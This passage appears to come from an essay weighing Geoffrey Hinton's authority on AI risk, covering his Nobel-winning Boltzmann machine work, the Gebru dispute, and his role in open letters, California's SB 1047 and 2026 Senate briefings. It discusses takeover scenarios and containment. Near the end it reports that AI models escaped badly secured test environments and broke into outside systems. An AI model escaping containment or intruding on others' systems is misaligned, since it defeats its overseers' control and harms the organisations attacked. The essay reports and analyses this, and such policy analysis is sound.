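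His argument about takeover also goes partly beyond his field. His claim that digital networks can learn more than brains falls within it, but his claims about whether officials would fall for a machine's persuasion, or whether rival states would cooperate, concern politics and institutions, where he has no more training than any other well-read person. Other computer scientists don't provide much of a check on such claims either. Gans recalls that Hinton made the radiology remark on stage beside Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, another prominent AI researcher, and that neither challenged it.

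The third step, from expertise to evidence, can be put in terms of odds. When an expert gives a warning, a listener should multiply their previous odds of danger by

$$\frac{P(\text{he warns} \mid \text{the danger is real})}{P(\text{he warns} \mid \text{the danger is not real})}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that Hinton would be twice as likely to sound the alarm if it were than if it weren't. His warning raises their estimate to about 9.5%. If they then give equal weight to reassurance from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and thinks people will stay in control, their estimate returns to 5%. Bengio sides with Hinton, but other builders don't. According to O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind the design of modern language models, called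 such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Counting eminent names therefore settles little, and a listener has to go back to the arguments.

Hinton's motives may make him more credible than his critics. His warning reflects badly on his own life's work, and people seldom do that without a serious reason. Strict regulation could also reduce the value of his investments in AI, which include a stake in Cohere, the company Gomez runs. Gomez, Huang and LeCun (who worked for Meta when he and Hinton first fell out over AI risk) all had commercial reasons to be reassuring.

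Still, Hinton has gained something from his warnings, because saying that a technology may surpass humanity implies that its inventors did something momentous. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, whom Google pushed out in 2019, accused him in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* of going on an "autumn-years redemption tour" and enjoying the "glow" of his penitence. Bengio told O'Brien that the main difference between them was that Hinton is "kind of a pessimistic person". That matters for the ratio above, because a pessimist is more likely to sound the alarm when nothing is wrong. The evidence about Hinton's motives is good reason to think he is sincere, but much weaker reason to think he is right.

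### Whether chatbots have experiences

Hinton's claim that some chatbots already have subjective experience is even less certain. He has argued in lectures that people misunderstand the phrase. On his account, someone who reports a subjective experience of pink elephants is saying what would have to be in the room for their eyes to be working properly, rather than describing objects in an inner theatre.

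He then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. An engineer puts a prism in front of the camera, and the arm points to the wrong place. When the engineer tells it about the prism, the chatbot replies that the object is really straight ahead, but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using the words "subjective experience" just as people do.

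The example shows that a machine could use the phrase correctly to report an error in perception. But most people who ask whether a machine is conscious want to know whether it feels like anything to be that machine, and Hinton's definition leaves this out. Many philosophers would reject it for that reason, though some share his suspicion of inner theatres. His skill with neural networks doesn't give him special authority on this question, and his claim, unlike his prediction about radiologists, has no deadline after which anyone could check it.

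The claim damages his credibility mainly because people attach it to his warning. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggested that extinction may be closer than people think "because Hinton believes AI may already be conscious". His argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) also presented his warning alongside a debate about machine consciousness. Readers who find the idea of conscious chatbots absurd may well dismiss the warning too, and Hinton makes this more likely when he calls AI systems "alien beings".

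### His silence over Timnit Gebru

Researchers in AI ethics have a complaint about Hinton that concerns Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru more than his forecasting. Google forced her out on 2 December 2020 after a long disagreement over her paper on the risks of large language models. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

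According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Google wanted its employees' names off the paper, and Gebru offered to remove hers if the company met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed it. Otherwise, she said, she would consider resigning. She then emailed colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and learned the next day that she no longer had a job. Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, who thanked Hinton warmly in 2023, said that her paper ignored too much relevant research. He later apologised for how the company had handled her exit.

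Hinton made no public comment at the time. On 2 May 2023, the day after news of his own departure, Jake Tapper asked him on television whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it is "easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first" (CNN, 2023). He added that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

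Whittaker called the ranking "stunning" and argued that harms from AI already threaten the existence of people with less money and power than Hinton. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out after Gebru, told O'Brien that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he kept quiet about her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views of it. He stood by the ranking, but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

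Hinton's ranking of the dangers is defensible. If there is a real chance that AI replaces humanity, that is worse than biased AI because it would happen to everyone, including the people bias already harms. His critics' remarks about privilege may explain why he worries about one danger more than another, but they don't show that the danger isn't real. However, Tapper had asked whether Hinton should have supported a colleague, and the relative size of two dangers doesn't answer that. Hinton's explanation to Rolling Stone India is better, because someone who has heard only conflicting accounts of a dismissal has a reason not to take sides. But he could have read the paper, and few people at Google were better placed to say publicly whether its warnings about language models were sound.

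Gebru arguably also made the better forecast. Two years before ChatGPT, when Hinton still thought superintelligence was far off, she and her colleagues warned that models trained on internet text would reproduce its prejudices.

Hinton said it is easier to speak after leaving, which is true of a man retiring at 75 with enough money for his family. Whittaker replied that easier doesn't mean more effective, and that staff who organise have more power than one who resigns. Gebru had tried to publish her concerns while at Google and lost her job, whereas Google, by Hinton's account, had encouraged him to stay. Hinton vouched for how responsibly Google had acted, but the company had treated him far better than it treated Gebru.

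## What the Nobel Prize added

Seventeen months after Hinton left Google, he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton University, who had signed the pause letter that Hinton declined to sign. They won it for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). The academy honoured research that began in the 1980s, and its announcement doesn't mention Hinton's warnings.

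### The Boltzmann machine

The work for which Hinton shared the prize builds on Hopfield's. In 1982 Hopfield described a network of units that are either on (1) or off (0), joined by connections whose weights are the same in both directions. Every pattern of on and off units has an energy, which is low when units joined by positive weights are on together. A unit switches on if its total input is positive and off if it isn't. These updates never raise the energy, and the network eventually settles into a stable pattern. If the weights give stored memories lower energy than similar patterns, a network that starts from a damaged memory, such as a misspelled word, will usually settle on the correct one. *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), by the Nobel Committee for Physics, explains that physicists use the same formula for the energy of a magnet.

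Between 1983 and 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues turned this into the Boltzmann machine by making the units switch at random. A unit with a large positive input almost always turns on, but one with an input near zero could go either way, so the network sometimes climbs out of a poor valley. After running for long enough, it visits each pattern $s$ with a probability that depends only on the pattern's energy:

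$$P(s) \propto e^{-E(s)/T}, \qquad E(s) = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}s_is_j - \sum_i \theta_i s_i$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, $\theta_i$ is a unit's own bias towards being on, and the "temperature" $T$ sets how random the switching is. With $T = 1$, a pattern with energy −5 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with energy −4. Some units are visible and hold data, such as the pixels of an image, and the others are hidden. The learning rule compares how often two units are on together when the visible units hold real data with how often this happens when the network runs freely and produces samples of its own:

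$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{own samples}}\right)$$

Repeating this makes the network's samples resemble the data. Hinton thinks of the two phases as waking and dreaming, and the negative data in his Forward-Forward algorithm serve much the same purpose as the dreams.

The rule is elegant but very slow, because the network has to settle in both phases before its weights can change. Seventeen years later Hinton found a faster version by removing the connections between hidden units and cutting the dreaming phase short. He and two colleagues then stacked several of these restricted machines, trained them one layer at a time and used backpropagation to finish the training. In 2009 two of his students used the method to beat existing systems at recognising fragments of speech, and in 2012 Google put the technique into Android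 phones.

Researchers soon found simpler ways to choose a network's starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines. In his Nobel lecture, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton compared the machines to enzymes because they had helped convince a field that had thought deep networks would never work, and after that nobody needed them.

### Whether it was physics, and whose

Some physicists objected within minutes of the announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, guessed that the Nobel had been "hit by AI hype", according to Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*. Sabine Hossenfelder called the work computer science and regretted losing the one day a year when friends ask physicists about physics. But Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 prize, wanted the award to keep spreading into new areas. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy noted that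 Nobel committees had rewarded practical inventions before, including the laser.

"I am not a physicist," Hinton said, in remarks reported by Fortune (2024), which also noted that no Nobel category fits computer science. For a couple of days he suspected he was dreaming. He put the odds of a psychologist winning the physics prize at one in two million and the odds of winning it in his own dream at one in two, which made the dream a million times more likely.

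The best evidence that the prizewinning work counts as physics concerns Hopfield's. *NERDS clarify AI's Physics Nobel* (Szell, Ma and Sinatra, 2024) refers to an earlier citation analysis that placed his 1982 paper among 3.2 million papers published outside physics journals but indistinguishable from physics papers by their citations. The same group included six other papers that had won physics Nobels. The article reports no such result for Hinton's work.

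The case for giving Hinton the physics prize rests on the first equation above, which comes from the nineteenth-century physics of gases. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, stresses this connection to statistical physics and adds that Hinton's doctoral adviser was a theoretical chemist with a strong leaning toward physics. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) also traces machine learning back to statistical mechanics. The philosopher Peter Ludlow had no objection to computer scientists winning, because computational models describe properties that must ultimately have a physical basis (Ludlow, in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics*). Ludlow's argument would make almost any science eligible for the prize. It is fair to say that Hinton used physics to build a learning program, while Hopfield worked as a physicist on a new kind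 of system.

For Hinton's warnings, the question hardly matters. They concern neural networks, and nobody doubts that he understands those.

The complaints about credit are more serious. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the citation to mean that Hinton had won for inventing backpropagation, which Hinton hadn't invented. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg made a similar protest on a mailing list, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. But the academy's announcement names the Boltzmann machine but not backpropagation. The committee does discuss backpropagation in its longer background paper, where it says that Hinton and his co-authors "reinvented" a scheme that others had already used.

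Marcus had a stronger case when he said it was unclear how Hinton had advanced physics. The committee cites the use of neural networks in finding the Higgs boson and imaging a black hole, but does not say that either relied on a Boltzmann machine.

Jürgen Schmidhuber went much further, calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a March 2025 reply to a notice about a panel discussion, Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). His case is stronger against Hopfield than against Hinton. Shun-ichi Amari had published a network in 1972 that stored patterns in its connections and recalled them from similar patterns. Hopfield cited other papers by Amari but not the 1972 one. The Nobel committee did cite it, as one of six references attached to a single sentence.

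Schmidhuber criticizes Hinton because the main Boltzmann machine paper of 1985 failed to mention earlier work. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965, Amari trained hidden units in 1967, and physicists described closely related magnetic models in 1975. The paper did omit this work, but none of it contains the learning rule shown above. Ivakhnenko and Lapa built up their layers by statistical regression, and the connections in the magnetic models are random, not learned from data. "Plagiarism" is too strong a word for these omissions, and Schmidhuber himself allows that some may have been unintentional.

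Schmidhuber also says that Boltzmann machines are irrelevant to modern AI, and Hinton partly agrees. They disagree about whether the machines were needed even as a step towards it. Analytics India Magazine reports that Schmidhuber credits his own team with showing that ordinary backpropagation on fast graphics chips was enough. That may be right, but the stacked machines may still have convinced speech researchers in 2009.

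Sejnowski probably had the best claim to a share of Hinton's prize. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that they contributed equally and that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person named". In the 1980s, when they expected to win the medicine prize for discovering how the brain works, they had agreed to split the money if only one of them got it. Hinton offered to pay, but Sejnowski refused because the award also covered later work. Instead, they used half of Hinton's 5.5 million kronor (about $500,000) to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories" about the brain. The other half went to an organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities in Canada to produce safe drinking water.

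### From the phone call to the banquet

Hinton began using the prize to support his warnings about AI within an hour or so of learning about it. At about three in the morning, Adam Smith of the Nobel website called him in California, brought up his fears and asked whether the award would make a difference. Hinton hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". So he first hoped to win an argument about language models, mainly against linguists who follow Noam Chomsky and think such systems don't process language as people do.

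He told Smith that he had no simple recipe for dealing with the danger of AI taking over. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he wanted governments to force the big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that firms like OpenAI couldn't put it "on the back burner". Smith asked about Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on limits to their own experiments. Hinton admired what they did but expected AI to be a lot harder to restrain, because it has many more practical uses than cloning.

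He was more specific at a press conference later that day, saying that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should make large companies provide the computing facilities for it (University of Toronto's *In his words*). This proposal is more useful than a general call for spending because academics can't test safety methods on the largest models without computers that only a few companies own.

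When BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, asked Hinton how he reconciled the prize with his warnings, he replied that the Nobel committee had also recognised his safety advocacy. The committee did not do so in its citation or background paper. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reports that Ellen Moons, who chaired the committee, did say at the award ceremony that people have a "collective responsibility" to use the technology safely and ethically. But speakers say that about many inventions, and her remark didn't endorse his fear that AI will escape human control.

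By December, Hinton was open about wanting his fame to give him more credibility on AI risks. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*.

In the interview recorded in Stockholm on 6 December, he gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in four to 19 years. He got that range by subtracting a year from his guess a year earlier of five to 20. He called it crazy to release the weights of large models, because criminals can retrain them for their own purposes. He also objected to training chatbots on everything available, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read. He said that anyone who was sure either that AI would be fine or that it would take over was crazy.

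Two days later he gave his Nobel lecture. He got a laugh by opening with the remark that he was about to do "something very foolish" and explain a complicated technical idea without equations, according to Kalvapalle (2024). His main example was a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. Hidden units represent possible edges in three dimensions, and the network can settle into either of two low-energy states, one for each way of seeing the cube. Hinton did not mention the risks of AI in the lecture. He finished by saying he was still optimistic that the brain would turn out to learn partly by unlearning things during sleep.

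Hinton left his warning for his banquet speech on 10 December, which was about 250 words long, nearly two-thirds of them about dangers. He began by saying that AI would raise productivity in almost every industry and would be wonderful for humanity if people shared the gains equally. He then listed surveillance, phishing, new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets, and asked governments and international organisations to deal with them urgently. Finally, he spoke about digital beings more intelligent than people, saying that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" of them.

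In one sentence of the speech, Hinton went beyond his 2023 warnings, saying there was now evidence that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first. He didn't say what the evidence was, but his October remark about OpenAI suggests one example. He had once praised Google for holding its chatbots back, and had blamed competition more than the companies. He asked for research on how to keep the new beings "from wanting to take control", so he was already looking beyond ways of restraining them. He also said that AI was good at human intuition rather than reasoning, a claim that soon became hard to maintain because AI now proves theorems.

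Hinton therefore kept his warning separate from the science, so people who heard only the lecture would not have known he was worried about AI.

### New audiences and an old nickname

News coverage of the award included Hinton's warning about AI from the start. The Jersey Evening Post (2024) led with AI's growing danger the day after the announcement. A day later, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) mentioned both his new title and his role in raising the alarm in its headline. *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* (Hemmadi, 2024) covered his banquet speech and took its headline from his closing words.

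The speech was still circulating in July 2025, when LADbible, a mass-market entertainment site, reprinted it and said that Hinton appeared to regret all of his work. But according to CJME, a Canadian radio station, he had told a press conference in Stockholm that he didn't regret the work, although he wished he had thought about safety sooner.

After the prize, strangers began asking Hinton for selfies, and a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board. Physicists also invited him to speak. He gave the University of Toronto's *2025 Martin Lecture in Physics* (2025) in February 2025 and a colloquium at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Ontario, that April (Hinton's *Boltzmann Machines* (2025)). Both talks were advertised as being about Boltzmann machines, so the physicists, the prize's most natural new audience, had come mainly for the science.

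Other invitations had less to do with his research, such as one to join Nobel Peace Prize laureates in a webinar on whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons (he thinks it's "a bad idea"). He has also signed joint appeals with other laureates. In 2025 the Royal Canadian Institute for Science gave him its Sandford Fleming Medal for science communication.

The nuclear webinar shows that a prize can bring its winner attention on subjects far from the work that earned it. Hinton can explain why a neural network might misread a radar signal, which is relevant, but he has no special knowledge of deterrence or military command. Even on neural networks, specialists learned nothing new from the prize, since they had known about his work for decades and he already had a Turing Award. The prize was more informative for people who had never heard of the Turing Award.

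Nobody seems to have published a count of Hinton's media mentions, or of searches for his name, before and after the prize. The nearest evidence is a study of other laureates, *Global and local "teachable moments"* (2018), in which Baram-Tsabari and Segev examined Google searches for science laureates named between 2012 and 2016. Searches stayed above half their peak for only about a week, though the pair's earlier work found that news coverage fades more slowly. But they chose science laureates because the public had usually never heard of them, and left out peace and literature winners because many were already famous. Hinton was more like the peace and literature winners. According to the Jordan Times, his face was on television screens around the world in the spring of 2023.

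Scientists may be less impressed by a Nobel than the public is. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that the average impact of laureates' new papers drops for two years after the award and recovers by the fourth year, which suggests that colleagues respond to the work rather than the prize. There is little reason to think that Yann LeCun, or anyone else who had rejected Hinton's argument in 2023, found it more convincing after he won.

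The prize probably added much less to Hinton's platform than his resignation had. Few people outside AI had heard of him before he left Google, and leaving made him a public figure within days. By October 2024, when he won the prize, he had already appeared on 60 Minutes, advised politicians, and made his main argument and his 10 to 20% estimate. Editors don't seem to have felt they had to use the new title either. CBS News in April 2025, and Fortune and the interviewer Kennedy in 2026, still called him the "godfather" in their headlines. "Nobel laureate" is most useful where there is no room to explain who he is, such as in a list of signatures under an open letter.

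## Open letters, bills and meetings with governments

Politicians sought Hinton's advice long before he won a Nobel Prize. In the week he left Google, he said that someone was asking to talk to him every two minutes. The White House, Elon Musk and Senator Bernie Sanders all contacted him, according to Royle's (2023) *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*.

Hinton, who called himself "not a policy guy", warned about AI's risks but proposed no policy. AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quotes him telling the EmTech audience, "I'm not sure there is a solution."

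Hinton called himself a socialist and opposed private ownership of the media and of "the means of computation". He expected to disagree with US officials about national security, because he was sure the defence department would consider AI safe only in its own hands, even though the United States was the only country to have used nuclear weapons.

No policy is known to have come from these first approaches. On 4 May White House officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the safety of their products, but Hinton's resignation three days earlier probably had little to do with it. By March 2025 Hinton wanted the Royal Society to expel Musk for damaging American scientific institutions. But Sanders, who in 2023 was proposing a tax on robots to protect workers' jobs, became over the next three years the politician who relied most openly on Hinton's warnings.

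### A sentence that almost anyone could sign

Four weeks after leaving Google, Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published on 30 May 2023. In one sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed keeping the statement to a single sentence so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign it.

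Hinton was listed first among the hundreds of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* highlighted three Turing Award winners among the signatories (Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman), along with professors from Chinese universities and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

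Unlike the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign, the new statement contained no specific demand. Sam Altman could sign it and keep training larger models. This made signatures easy to collect, but it also left no clear way to tell whether a government had complied.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". The White House press secretary responded that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He had already met the heads of the three leading laboratories in the week before the statement appeared, so the statement's own effect on him cannot be isolated.

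Critics suspected that the company heads wanted publicity or favorable regulation. Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the dangers from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies." Hinton was harder to suspect of these motives because he had just given up his Google salary. Still, the executives' warning that their own products might cause human extinction would have made headlines without him.

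In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, which Britain did not introduce.

### A third of the research budget

By then Hinton had made a much more specific demand in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper he wrote with 24 others, including Bengio as lead author. *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for a second summit. The University of Oxford's announcement (2024) listed Hinton first among the notable co-authors and described him as the most cited computer scientist in the world. In the same announcement, one co-author complained that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do.

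The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on governments to require companies to register their most advanced models, protect whistleblowers and let outside auditors in. Stricter rules would take effect automatically once models reached certain capability levels. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, rather than regulators having to prove them dangerous.

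A third is a large share. Suppose a company spends 5% of its research budget on safety and 95% on making its models more capable. If it moves to one third without raising the total, its spending on capability falls by

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.667}{0.95} \approx 30\%$$

A company that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so the demand made more sense as a rule for everyone than as an appeal to conscience. It would also be hard to enforce. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so an accountant could reasonably classify that work as either safety research or product development.

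At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks but made no promise about budgets. Hinton kept the earlier figure of about a third but applied it to computing power, telling CBS News in April 2025 that laboratories should devote that share to safety research. CBS asked the laboratories what share they devoted at the time, and none gave a number.

Hinton also signed two appeals that Western and Chinese scientists drew up together in 2024. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories of statements from Beijing and Venice. According to Fortune (2024), the Venice group asked that September for each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders, and for these authorities to cooperate. In the long term, the group wanted a new international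 body to make sure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including registering models and setting "tripwires", warning signs that trigger action when a model reaches them.

Hinton had endorsed an international body two years before he signed the better-known letter on containment. The Venice statement also shows what kind of agreement with China he thinks is possible. He has said that no country would accept inspectors at every server, but a state could report incidents and adopt minimum precautions without giving up AI.

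### The California bill

Hinton came closest to changing the law in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill known as SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's failures led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

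In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's political leaders in support of the bill, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Because only four people signed the letter, each name carried more weight than it would have among hundreds. Musk also backed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several AI scientists well known to politicians, including LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

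The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, nine days before the Nobel announcement. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Many other opponents had worried that the rules would burden small developers, and extending the law to smaller models to meet Newsom's objection would have increased that burden.

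A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It has no shutdown requirement and drops the earlier bill's approach to liability for catastrophes. Some of what Hinton supported became law, but by then Newsom had commissioned his own expert report on the subject, co-led by Li. That report is a more obvious influence on SB 53 than the letter, whose advice he had already rejected.

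### The call for a ban

In October 2025 Hinton went much further and signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The call was organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter. When BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* appeared, more than 1,500 people had signed, including computer scientists, politicians, religious leaders, artists and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

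The prohibition was to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. The ban could therefore end in principle, though "broad consensus" would be hard to reach in a field where LeCun and Hinton have disagreed for years.

Hinton would not sign the call for a six-month pause in 2023, but he signed one for an indefinite prohibition in 2025. This is odd, because his practical objection to the pause, that China and others would carry on, applies at least as strongly to the prohibition. The best explanation is probably that the two documents ask for different things. The pause would have stopped work on GPT-4's successor, which Hinton expected to be useful, whereas the prohibition applies to a technology that he thinks could escape everyone's control, including China's. He may also have lost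 some confidence that companies would behave well, given what he had said about them at the Nobel banquet.

Neither explanation solves the problem of enforcement, and Hinton does not expect countries to stop building AI. His signature is easier to understand as a statement of what should happen than as a prediction.

### Sanders and the Senate

On 18 November 2025, Sanders publicly interviewed Hinton at Georgetown University in Washington. Both men argued that AI could harm working-class people most by replacing their jobs, according to The Hoya, the university's student newspaper. Sanders complained that Congress was hardly discussing the subject.

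Sanders cited the conversation when he described his investigation of AI, which he had begun months before as the senior non-Republican on the Senate's health and labour committee. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Kashmir Reader reported that he later posted a long statement pairing Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate with a warning from Bengio. At the time, he was promoting a bill to pause construction of new data centres.

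This is the clearest sign of Hinton's influence on any politician. In 2023 Sanders was talking about robots and wages, and he later added extinction, citing Hinton's estimate of the odds. This doesn't prove that Hinton changed Sanders's mind. Sanders already distrusted technology companies and had good reason to quote a famous scientist who agreed with him. He also quoted Bengio.

By September 2026 the attack on Hugging Face had given senators of both parties a concrete reason to worry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just quit Anthropic, saying in a post that neither company took the dangers seriously. Sanders, who had already introduced legislation to pause AI development, mentioned the post in a letter inviting all senators to a private briefing. Curi (2026), who saw the letter, reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting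 alarm* that the briefing would last an hour on the afternoon of 16 September. Hinton would speak with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack.

Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Three years earlier, the Senate had opened a series of private AI forums with a meeting that included Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Sanders's choice of speakers protected the briefing from the charge that companies were writing their own rules, but it left senators with nobody to argue the other side.

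Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma reports that, by Hinton's account, the senators responded well when he compared regulating AI to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. The meeting was private, so his impression is the main evidence of how they received the comparison.

That same week, Hinton commented on a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would give the government a "kill switch" for AI systems made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether every search engine and drug-prescription tool would also need a switch. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026)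 reports that a senator had cited Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate on the Senate floor. But Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run, a view that follows from his argument about persuasion.

Anyone who wants a law against dangerous AI can quote Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate, including someone whose law he thinks would fail. Members of Congress have taken up the figure much more readily than his views on what to do.

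A week after the briefing, on 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, PBS News, 2026). The ban would be permanent and the agency would be a Cabinet department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

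Despite the timing, Hinton is not known to have helped write the bill. Sanders had already been working on a pause, and staff can't normally design a Cabinet department in a week. At most, Hinton influenced the bill indirectly, through the Georgetown event, the briefing and the call for a prohibition he had signed the year before.

An AI safety bill with a better chance of passing was already in trouble. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Two days before the briefing, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of these talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to talk of a "partnership" with the companies.

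Nearly two weeks after Hinton spoke to the senators, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, described the negotiations as stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could not work through a bill until after the November election. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The new Congress meets in January 2027, a third of the way through Hinton's year. Any bill not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

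### The letter on containment

On 13 October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in signing a letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to oversee standards for containment (barriers that keep a model from reaching outside systems) and keep a register of serious security incidents that should eventually become public. They also wanted new models of this kind to start out cut off from external networks and under independent oversight. The signatories asked organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict standards at once, without waiting for governments.

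A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an agreement at the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough because models had already got out of badly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

This request has the best evidence behind it of any Hinton has signed. Anyone who accepts that the incidents happened can support better containment without believing that AI might take over. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Even if he is right, engineering failures are a reason for engineering standards, like those governments already set for bridges.

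Four days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the Union's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration took a possibly more useful step by lifting a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for testing. No international containment body existed by early December, seven weeks after the letter, though creating one would usually take longer than that.

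Hinton was one of 400 signatories, but Reuters named only him and Bengio in its opening sentence. His signature usually helps get such letters into the news, where officials may read about them. Bengio's signature has much the same effect, and he also signed the 2023 statement, the California letter and the call for a ban, so nobody can measure Hinton's separate effect. Others did most of the organising.

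### A steering wheel and a ban

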